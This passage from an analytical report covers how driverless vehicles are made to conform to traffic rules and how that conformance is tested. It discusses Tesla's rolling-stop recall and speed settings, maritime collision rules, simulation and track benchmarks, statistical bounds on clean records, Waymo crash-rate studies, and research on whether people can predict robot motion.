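The opposite lane may not be empty, however. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. With a maximum braking rate of 3.5 m/s², the car needed almost 13 m to stop and could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the software swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the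 vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

Under the second ranking, the car therefore takes a harder impact to avoid blame. This is partly defensible, because people in the opposite lane are where they should be and reasonably expect the car to stay out. But a maker has an obvious interest in ranking blame above harm, and the UN draft's ban on *causing* collisions could encourage that. An applicant should state where it ranks fault and how much extra harm its software will allow in order to avoid fault.

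### When people do not follow the written rule

Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping. In October 2020 Tesla added this habit to its driver-assistance software, which it called Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held:

- the driver had turned the feature on;
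- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the feature in all 53,822 affected vehicles. Tesla knew of no crash or injury that the feature had caused. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there were "no safety issues". But the recall report states that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of collision. A year later, according to Fortune (2023), NHTSA pressed Tesla into recalling 362,758 vehicles for faults that again included incomplete stops, and also failures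 to follow speed limits.

Autonomous cars are still under pressure to drive as people do. Ludwick said Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars became disruptive and would have kept the company from growing in a city as busy as San Francisco. Bindley reports that one Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers, and another set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A resident also passed on a friend's account of a rolling stop, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

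Tesla has gone further with speed. Its US drivers can choose a mode called Mad Max. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* quotes Tesla as saying it offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next mode down. In October 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla about the mode. The agency had just opened an investigation into 2.9 million vehicles with FSD, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

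In Europe, Tesla instead offered a setting called Speed Offset, which let the car exceed the limit by up to 50%. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that a Belgian road-safety group tested the system around Brussels in September 2026 and found that it broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones. It often drove at 44 km/h in zones it had correctly recognised, according to *Tesla FSD* (Machnig, 2026). That speed is just within the 50% margin, but a car at 44 km/h has more than twice the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h.

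ETSC, the road-safety council, argued that letting Tesla's FSD exceed the speed limit by up to 50% breached both UN and EU rules. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10%, which allows 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

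Several authorities have relied on the fact that FSD still has a driver. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) quotes Estonian and Danish officials who approved the system because the driver remains responsible. This is a weak answer to whether the system conforms, because the driver may choose the setting, but the maker decided how far above the speed limit it goes. It also doesn't carry over to a driverless truck, which has nobody on board to hold responsible.

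### Whether to match local practice

The best reason for matching common practice is that other people plan around it. Officials interviewed for the Federal Highway Administration's *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development* said that breaking a traffic law is sometimes acceptable in practice, for example to get past an incident, and that a machine that reads the law conservatively may violate local custom. A driver who expects a rolling stop may brake late behind a truck that stops completely. Waymo says assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. A truck that holds up traffic could also fail the UN's disruption clause.

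But this argument applies mainly to people in other vehicles. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard by starting to accelerate as soon as he was out of its path. The car was behaving more like a local driver than he had learned to expect from a Waymo. Pedestrians and cyclists also bear most of the risk from speeding and rolling stops, and they gain little from either.

A person who rolls through a stop sign makes that decision for a single junction, often a familiar one, but a software setting repeats it in every car, at every junction that meets its conditions. Common practice isn't much of a standard either, since most of the drivers recorded on German motorways broke at least one rule.

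A maker can get much of the benefit without breaking the law by copying careful local drivers where the law leaves a choice, such as how early to edge forward to signal a turn. Where the law plainly forbids what most people do, a maker that copies them is in effect changing the rule without asking anyone. The rolling-stop recall suggests that a regulator may object even when nobody has been hurt.

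### Departure at sea

The collision regulations at sea, an international convention of 1972, allow ships to depart from them in some cases. Rule 2 requires seafarers to take account of special circumstances that may make a departure "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under the same rule, nothing in the regulations excuses a ship, its owner, master or crew for neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", so a master who kept every other rule can still be at fault for poor seamanship.

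Practice has a different role at sea than at a stop sign. "The ordinary practice of seamen" means what competent seafarers do, and it adds to the written duties. A careless habit would be no defence, however common.

The regulations also say how a departure should unfold. When two power-driven ships are crossing and risk colliding, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. It has to act early and clearly, and should avoid passing ahead of the other if it can. The other is the *stand-on* vessel, and its duties change as the danger grows:

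1. At first it must keep its course and speed, so that the give-way ship knows what to avoid.
2. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the give-way ship cannot prevent a collision alone.

A stand-on ship that acts at the second stage should, where possible, avoid turning to port (left) for a ship on its port side. A give-way ship that finally acts will probably turn to starboard, so the two could turn toward each other. This restriction keeps the stand-on ship fairly predictable even after it stops waiting for the other to act. The rules give no distances for these stages, so the maker of an autonomous ship has to choose them and defend the choice.

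The duties apply to pairs of ships, and a third ship can make them contradict each other. Suppose one vessel is crossing from an autonomous ship's starboard side while another crosses from port. The ship must give way to the first, usually by turning or slowing down, but must hold its course and speed for the second. Ranking giving way above standing on seems reasonable, because the regulations already let a stand-on vessel act when it has to, but the vessel to port may be planning to pass behind a ship it expects to hold its course. A good officer would often slow down or turn well before either duty began, and a test should reward software that does the same.

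Trials in busy waters have begun to cover such traffic. In 2022 a Japanese consortium ran the container ship *Suzaku* from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back. The trip took about 40 hours, nearly all of it under automatic control, and the consortium reported more than a hundred avoidance manoeuvres. That total is encouraging, but an examiner would also need to know how often several ships converged at once and which duty the software prioritised when they did.

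The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* says that the code aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and that the ships must still comply with the mandatory conventions that apply to them. The code took effect on 1 July but is not yet mandatory. According to gCaptain, the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that under the present code the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore. The master is therefore responsible for a departure under Rule 2, but a master ashore may not see the danger in time to judge whether the departure was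 necessary.

### Keep departures accountable

Critics can argue that permitting departures defeats the purpose of certifying by conformance. If the machine may break a rule for a good reason, the maker can find one after every violation, and an examiner can no longer tell a fault from a decision. Ludwick, for example, would not discuss particular incidents with Bindley and said that the cars make common-sense decisions that involve trade-offs, a claim no outsider can check.

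Makers can reply that they can limit each departure in advance, record it and justify it. Tesla's rolling-stop feature partly supports them. Tesla had defined its conditions precisely enough for NHTSA to discuss the operating limits with the company and get the feature removed before any known injury. Speed Offset had a numerical cap, so the Dutch authority could approve a lower one. Regulators could have done neither if the behaviour had been implicit in a system trained to imitate drivers.

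The same cases show that limits are not enough. The rolling-stop feature had been on the road for 15 months before the recall, so a maker should disclose its limits before using them. The feature also had no justification beyond convenience, since nothing prevented the cars from stopping. Departing from a rule is easier to justify for the truck behind the van, because every option breaks some rule.

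For each departure, the maker should be able to produce the sensor data, the options the software considered, their scores and the ranking in force at the time. A rulebook makes this easier, because the maker can identify the rule on which each rejected option lost. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* adds that insurers who want to recover costs from a manufacturer will depend on authenticated vehicle data and an audit trail of the code that was running. The raw sensor data matter most, because if the truck mistakes a queue for a parked van, its scores will still support crossing the line, and only the images will show the error.

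Emergencies are harder because nobody can list them all in advance. Rule 2 is a workable model. It allows departures only in immediate danger, and whoever departs must be ready to show that the danger existed. A maker could accept the same burden of proof and report how often its vehicles use the exception. If the truck uses it several times a week on six fixed routes, either the truck is driving badly or the maker is using the exception for something other than immediate danger.

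## Test conformance and say what a pass proves

The maker of the delivery truck now has its traffic rules in checkable form and a list of the departures it will allow, but it still has to show that the truck behaves accordingly. Makers usually start in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody, then move to a closed track, to real roads with a monitor running, and finally to the records of vehicles in service. The conditions become more realistic along the way, but the tester has less control over what the vehicle encounters.

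### Simulation with automatic rule checkers

A simulator can put a car in front of the same no-entry sign thousands of times while a program checks each run for violations. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is such a test for 34 traffic signs. It places the signs on road layouts from maps of Moscow and arranges each scene so that the car has to decide to obey. At a no-entry sign, for example, the forbidden road is the shorter way to the destination. At a give-way sign, a convoy sets off along the main road just as the car arrives.

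A run counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Otherwise a car that never moved could get a perfect score. On 5,800 test scenes, eight existing planners (programs that choose a car's path and speed) succeeded between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time.

The planners with those very low scores had no information about the signs, and a human driver would also fail with every sign covered up. The scores show that a planner doesn't learn these rules just by learning to drive. When the researchers gave one planner the signs as input and trained it on runs that obeyed them, its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. On a sample of the scenes, hiding the signs again cut its success rate from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it had learned to respond to signs and not just to drive more carefully.

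Smirnova and colleagues list several things their test leaves out. The planners receive each sign as data, so a sign hidden by a tree never causes a mistake. Each scene tests one main rule, so conflicts between rules seldom arise. The test also omits rules without signs, such as keeping a sufficient distance.

The other traffic in a simulation may also break fewer rules than real traffic does. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings from Chinese junctions with traffic lights, reports possible wrong-way driving by 4.28% of motor vehicles in Xi'an. If a truck is tested only among law-abiding simulated drivers, a pass does not show that it can cope with wrong-way driving.

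Other tools search for situations that cause violations. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one that made Baidu's Apollo driving software break rules on traffic lights, stop signs and speeding more often than an earlier tool did. *ROMAN* (2026) steers its search towards the worst violations, using a language model to score each one for severity and likelihood. Such searches are good for finding faults, but the number of violations they find doesn't show how often the software would break rules in ordinary driving, because the tools pick hard cases.

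One solution is to track how much rarer each hard case is in real traffic than in testing. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made simulated drivers behave dangerously more often than real ones do, then corrected the crash counts for the difference. If a dangerous cut-in happened in one in 10,000 real encounters but one in 10 simulated encounters, each resulting simulated crash would count as a thousandth of a crash.

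They used this method to estimate that Autoware, an open-source driving system, would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. To check the simulator, they compared its human drivers with Michigan crash records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, and the real ones had 3.00. This is evidence that the simulator captures how people drive around each other, but weaker evidence that it captures how they would react to a machine that brakes at odd moments.

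### Track tests

On a track, a real vehicle has to rely on its own sensors and brakes. Liu and colleagues drove a Tesla Model 3 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, through two of the 14 basic skills in their test. One involved another vehicle and the other a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The car passed both at several levels of difficulty. The team presented this as a demonstration that the method works on a track, and two skills are far too few to certify a car.

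All 14 skills were tested only on Autoware, in simulation. Cut-in cases were graded by how hard the tested vehicle would have to brake, compared with human drivers in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The hardest cases that counted required braking that fewer than 1% of those drivers had used. Each case was run three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills.

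Some of those passes would worry an authority applying the UN ban on unreasonable disruption to traffic. Autoware over-reacted to cut-ins in 81% of cases, and in 71% it waited several seconds after a pedestrian had cleared the crossing. A test that counts only collisions rewards this kind of driving, so the truck's maker should record delays too.

Track tests are slow and expensive, so they cover few cases. A maker that knows the cases in advance can also tune its software to them. An examiner can make this harder by choosing the exact speeds and gaps on the day of the test.

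### Monitored tests on real roads

Jian and colleagues used a language model to derive driving requirements from Chinese law, and tested their monitor on 20 research vehicles at a national competition. The vehicles drove on real roads among virtual traffic, so a failure to yield endangered nobody. The team designed 15 scenarios to induce violations, using situations in which human drivers often break the rules. The scenarios combined road markings with virtual vehicles that appeared on cue. A computer in each car's boot compared the car's path with the legal requirements.

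More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to a road user with priority, such as an emergency vehicle, oncoming traffic at a junction without lights, or a pedestrian at a marked crossing. Seventeen crossed lane markings illegally, for example by driving over a double solid yellow line. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid hitting, without representing who has priority. This seems plausible, since a car can avoid hitting pedestrians without yielding to them.

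These figures are little guide to how commercial fleets behave. The entries came from research institutions, which rarely have a robotaxi company's years of driving on the same streets, and a competing team may care more about its score than about obeying lane markings. The scenarios were also deliberately difficult. The percentages count systems that committed a violation, so a system that straddled a line once counts the same as one that did so repeatedly. To judge a commercial fleet, an examiner would need to run the same scenarios with its vehicles, and ideally with human drivers too.

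The virtual traffic presumably reaches the car as data. If so, the test doesn't show whether the car's cameras would have detected a real ambulance.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the truck breaks a certain rule in a share *p* of the encounters where the rule applies. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record is hard to reconcile with any *p* that would make it less than 5% likely. The limit is the solution of

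(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which is close to *p* = 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. With 3,000 clean encounters, the maker can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

The maker can't claim much more than that, because a truck that broke the rule once in every 2,000 encounters would still have a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a violation. If the truck commits one violation, the maker needs about 4,750 encounters in total to support the same claim.

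The bound is a useful check on perfect test results. Autoware passed the cut-in test without a collision in 36 cases, or 108 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the upper bound on its collision rate would be about 2.7%. That is above the 2.6% collision rate that made Autoware fail the test for turning left across oncoming traffic, so the cut-in result does not rule out an equally bad rate.

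Only encounters to which the rule applies count towards *n*. A truck that meets a police officer directing traffic once a week would take 58 years to collect 3,000 such encounters, and a fleet of 100 such trucks would take about seven months. Most of the evidence for rare situations therefore has to come from simulation and track tests.

The encounters must also be independent, which is doubtful for a truck on six fixed routes. If all 3,000 took place at the same 20 junctions, they are good evidence about those junctions but closer to a sample of 20 for junctions in general, which gives an upper bound of about 14%.

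Strictly, a software update to the truck resets *n* to zero, because the old record doesn't guarantee that the new version behaves the same way. That would be excessive for a change to the door locks, but not for a change to the planner. A reasonable compromise is to replay recorded encounters through the new software and count the old record at a discount. If the authority counts each old encounter as a tenth of a new one, 3,000 old encounters count as 300. The new version then starts with a bound of 1 in 100 and needs another 2,700 clean encounters to get back to 1 in 1,000. The discount is a judgement, so the maker should agree it with the authority before the update.

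When the truck moves to a new city, its software stays the same but the situations it encounters change. The old figure still describes the old city. The new city may have tram lanes, different signs or more cyclists, and the maker has no clean record with any of them. The old evidence carries over only for rules and situations that the maker can show both cities share.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

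Vehicles in service provide far more experience than any test, but the main American records cover crashes, so a violation that causes no injury or damage usually doesn't appear in them. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), operators don't have to report their mileage either, and only Waymo does so for its driverless cars. Without mileage, outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

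Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

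| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

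The intervals for Waymo's own figures are calculated from the number of crashes those figures imply, treating the human rates as exact. The last interval is wide because it is based on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also favored Waymo, with 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among drivers overall.

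The weak point in the police-report comparison is deciding which crashes to count. Operators had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They said yes or maybe for 22% of them.

That judgement is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, of which the researchers counted 64. At the human rate, the count would have been about 203, so the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the other 308. The federal records mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers dismissed across all companies. Counting 16% of Waymo's dismissed crashes as well would still leave its rate 44% below the human one.

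Operators also write the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify them. In 237 of the 512 crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the description did not mention the police and the model classed the crash as not reportable. Jang also notes that about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in injuries per crash between driverless cars and human drivers.

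Even 50 million miles can be too few to show that autonomous cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues, but human drivers had only about one per 45 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate.

In Austin, a new city for Waymo at the time, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above the human one. They had only two Waymo crashes to go on, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate, or to other companies.

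### Whether conformance predicts safety

The crash rates show that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the roads they use, but not that obeying traffic rules is the reason. Waymo's cars drove into police stops and closed lanes on freeways, and California restricted the company's permit, while its crash rates stayed far below those of human drivers. So a fleet can have a good crash record and still break rules in ways that an authority won't accept.

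The low rate of one kind of crash does fit the theory that conformance helps. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle at 0.09 times the human rate (95% interval 0.02 to 0.37), as one would expect of cars that keep a sufficient distance. But fast reactions would also lower the rate, and one can't tell from a crash record how much each contributed.

Simulation gives a more direct comparison. Smirnova and colleagues ranked nine planners by how often they obeyed signs and reached their destination, and again by how often they crashed. Planners that ranked higher on the first measure tended to crash less, with a correlation of −0.93 between the rankings, where −1 means a perfect reversal. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring, because a car that crashes on the way doesn't reach its destination. The sample is also less varied than it seems, since five of the nine planners were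 versions of the same one.

For signs that restrict a car's route, the correlation was close to zero (0.07). This makes sense because driving the wrong way down an empty street breaks the law without causing a crash. The retrained planner always obeyed one of these signs but still crashed in 37.5% of runs there.

In tests, Autoware never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing, but it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of runs. It could still get full marks for pedestrians on a checklist of priority rules, so passing such a checklist doesn't prove that a system avoids hitting them.

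Conformance seems to predict safety best for rules that keep vehicles apart, such as those on following distance and giving way. It is weak evidence of how a vehicle will respond when somebody else breaks a rule. Measuring how well conformance predicts safety would require violations per encounter and crashes per mile from the same fleet, but Waymo's safety figures include only the crashes. An authority could ask for both as a condition of a permit.

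### Models of a careful driver

On 13 September 1899, Henry Bliss stepped off a streetcar in New York and a passing car hit him. He died the next day, the first person known to have died in a car crash in the United States. The city had no traffic code until 1903, and the driver had broken no traffic law. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, use the case in *Being good (at driving)* (2025) to show why obeying the law is not enough to be a good driver. The driver was squeezing between the streetcar and a parked truck, and arguably should have expected passengers to step out.

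A *careful-driver model* quantifies part of this idea by specifying how quickly a good driver would notice a hazard and how hard that driver would then brake. A tester puts the model and the automated vehicle through the same emergency and compares the results.

In an invented example, the truck is travelling at 20 m/s when a car pulls in front of it at a steady 10 m/s. The model driver reacts after 1 second and brakes at 7 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 m before the driver brakes, and by another 7.1 m before the speeds match, so the model driver avoids a collision if the car pulls in more than 17.1 m ahead. If the car pulls in 20 m ahead and the truck hits it, the truck fails. If the gap was 15 m, the model driver would have crashed too, so the tester would not fail the truck for crashing.

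UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, includes two such models. One, from Japan's carmakers, represents a competent and careful driver in a few kinds of conflict. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates the risk and brakes in proportion to it. Waymo's own model, NIEON, represents a driver who is not impaired and has "eyes on the conflict". That is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo uses NIEON to test how well its cars avoid collisions, but not to compare crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles unimpaired, attentive drivers cover.

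The choice of model can determine whether a system passes. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which neither of the regulation's models matched recordings of real drivers. The Japanese model generally reacted later than people did, and the Fuzzy Safety Model reacted earlier. If the model driver in the example took 1.5 seconds to react, it would need a gap of 22.1 m, and the truck's crash at 20 m would no longer count as a failure.

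A rule checklist and a careful-driver model catch different faults. A checklist applies throughout a drive, but covers only duties that someone has written down. Testers can also use a model to judge the truck when another driver caused the danger and no rule covered how the truck should respond. But models like NIEON apply only once a conflict is developing. They would show whether the driver in 1899 braked in time, but not whether he should have slowed down before anyone stepped off the streetcar. To check whether the truck slows down early enough, its maker could compare the truck's speed with the speeds of careful drivers passing stopped buses on the same routes.

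## Check whether people can predict and trust the machine

A truck can keep every rule on its register and still leave the people around it unsure what it will do next. The first argument for conformance was that human drivers would find a rule-keeping car easier to anticipate, and makers also hope that people will trust a vehicle they can anticipate. The truck's maker can test both claims if it keeps three measures apart:

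- *correct prediction*: how often people are right about what the vehicle will do next;
- *stated trust*: what people say about relying on it;
- *behaviour*: what people do near it, such as how long they wait before crossing.

A person may distrust a truck because they correctly predict that it won't slow down. People may also say a truck is safe but still wait for it to stop.

### Experiments with a reaching robot

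Dragan and colleagues found that predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, can conflict with legible motion, which reveals the goal early. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes their task, which was much simpler than traffic. A hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. Most people would expect it to take the direct path, but at first that path could lead to either object. A path that bends away from the wrong object reveals the goal sooner.

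The researchers recruited 432 people online to watch a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human make the reach. One group knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated on a seven-point scale how well the real path matched it. The other group stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and got more points for an early correct answer and none for a wrong one.

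The direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The bent path was more legible, scoring 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct path, where random guessing would have scored 2.5. Matching expectations and being legible therefore do conflict, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

With HERB, the direct path matched people's expectations no better than the bent one. When the team asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. A driverless truck has an advantage because traffic rules give observers a shared idea of what it should do, but the rules help only if people believe that the truck follows them.

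A second experiment tested how far a robot should exaggerate. Legibility improved as the path bent more, then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw half of the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. Similarly, a truck that brakes a little early shows a pedestrian that it is yielding, but if it stops 50 m short of the crossing, the pedestrian may think it has broken down.

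Asking people whether a machine was predictable is a poor substitute for testing their predictions. In a later experiment, 18 people prepared tea orders alongside a robot and had to work out which cup it was reaching for. They needed a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, but they tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable. When 16 other people compared the motions without having to work out the goal, they said about 70% of the time that the predictable one was closer to what they expected. The people preparing tea seem to have rated how easy the robot made their job.

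The truck's maker could run a similar test with video clips that freeze two seconds before the truck either yields or drives on. With equal numbers of each, a viewer who always answers "yield" would score 50%. If the truck yielded in 90% of the clips, that viewer would score 90% without learning anything from its motion. Repeating the test with clips of careful human drivers at the same junctions would show whether the truck is easier to predict than they are.

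### How people behave near automated vehicles

*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from six American cities to study near-collisions with pedestrians. The vehicle was a self-driving test car with conspicuous sensors in 411 of them and an ordinary car in 2,404. Pedestrians walked more slowly near the test cars, averaging 1.08 m/s compared with 1.28 m/s near ordinary cars. They also changed their movement sooner after a test car changed its own, mostly within 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

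This looks like caution, but the comparison can't show what made people cautious. Pedestrians may have recognised the test car from its sensors, or it may have driven differently from the cars around it. A quick reaction could also mean that the pedestrian either understood the car or was nervous. Pu and colleagues also report that pedestrians yielded in 46% of encounters with automated vehicles and 37% with ordinary ones, but these figures come from simulated pedestrians trained on the same recordings.

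To separate the causes, the maker could test the truck with and without markings that show it is automated, using both a strict and a more human-like driving style each time. The experiment should include cyclists as well as pedestrians, because a truck overtakes cyclists at close range.

In an earlier virtual-reality study, which Pu and colleagues cite, pedestrians trusted automated vehicles more when the vehicles drove defensively and when the crossing had traffic signals. Waymo says that assertive driving makes its cars more predictable. Both claims could be true, since one is about trust and the other about prediction. Defensive driving also differs from strictly following the rules, because a defensive car may slow down where no rule requires it.

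Studies of drivers are further complicated because automation changes which vehicles people follow. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) describes a simulator experiment designed to deal with this. Its 63 drivers passed through three motorway sections with four different shares of automated trucks, and the analysis separates changes in how people follow a given kind of vehicle from changes in the mix of vehicles ahead. Suppose drivers always stay 2 seconds behind a human-driven truck and 1.5 seconds behind an automated one. If the automated share rises from 20% to 60%, the average gap falls from 1.9 to 1.7 seconds, although nobody has changed their habits.

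### Why other drivers run into automated cars

If automated cars stop when other drivers don't expect it, crash records should show more collisions from behind. Early records seemed to show this. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 and found that 62% were rear-end collisions. The automated vehicle was stationary in 41% of all the crashes and slowing down in another 10%. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 14 real and two simulated rear-end collisions. In all but one of the 16, the other vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

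These shares don't show that other drivers hit automated cars more often per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 15 of them another vehicle hits them from behind. An automated fleet that avoids four-fifths of the other 85 crashes, but gets hit from behind just as often, has 32 crashes over the same distance. Collisions from behind then make up 47% of its crashes instead of 15%, even though there are no more of them.

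Operators also report crashes more fully than private drivers do, which adds to the difference. According to CBT News, private drivers fail to report about a third of even their injury crashes, so a light tap at a red light is much more likely to be recorded for a robotaxi than for a private car. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), researchers discarded about a quarter of the automated-vehicle reports because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't crashes.

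Jang reduced this problem by looking only at rear-end crashes with an injury, a deployed airbag or a towed vehicle. In those crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. Fleets also tow lightly damaged cars, so towing is a doubtful sign of severity, but the ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150 under other definitions of a reportable crash.

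Jang was right to determine which vehicle hit the other from the points of contact rather than the operators' descriptions. In 26 crashes where the contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, a language model reading the operator's description agreed only 7 times.

The low ratio could mean that driverless cars seldom hit others, that others often hit them, or both. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead at 0.09 times the human rate. If that figure is 0.121 times the corresponding figure for being hit from behind, others hit Waymo's cars at roughly 0.74 times the human rate (0.09 / 0.121). Jang's other ratios give results from 0.6 to 1.17. The two studies cover different crashes, and the 0.09 is very uncertain, so we can't tell from this whether a driverless car is more likely than a human driver to be hit from behind. But most of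 the imbalance could come from driverless cars hitting others so rarely.

Time spent stationary is another possible cause, since a car that waits longer gives others more time to hit it. Jang compared how often automated and human-driven vehicles in the same position were stationary at impact:

| Type of crash | Automated | Human-driven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
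| Other vehicle or own vehicle turning into the same road | 42% | 5% |
| Straight paths crossing | 20% | 0.4% |

In crashes other than rear-end ones, the automated car was stationary far more often. This could mean that it stops in awkward places, or that it manages to stop before someone else's mistake leads to a collision.

In rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary less often than human-driven ones. Jang concludes that the data show no sign of abrupt braking or other behavior causing extra collisions from behind. That seems too generous, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it. Investigators would need to know how hard the front car braked in the last few seconds before the crash, and whether the driver behind could see why.

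Matched comparisons are also inconclusive. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites a study in which automated vehicles were more prone to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than when a person drove them. This holds the vehicle constant, but people may take over in different traffic than the software drives in. Jang describes another study that matched crashes by conditions and found automated vehicles less likely to crash in most conditions, though about twice as likely when turning. However, that study mixed driverless cars with driver-assistance systems.

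The truck's maker can collect better evidence than any of these studies had. The truck can record each hard stop, the reason for it, and how close the vehicle behind came. Human-driven trucks on the same six routes could carry the same recorder.

### When people know the vehicle will yield

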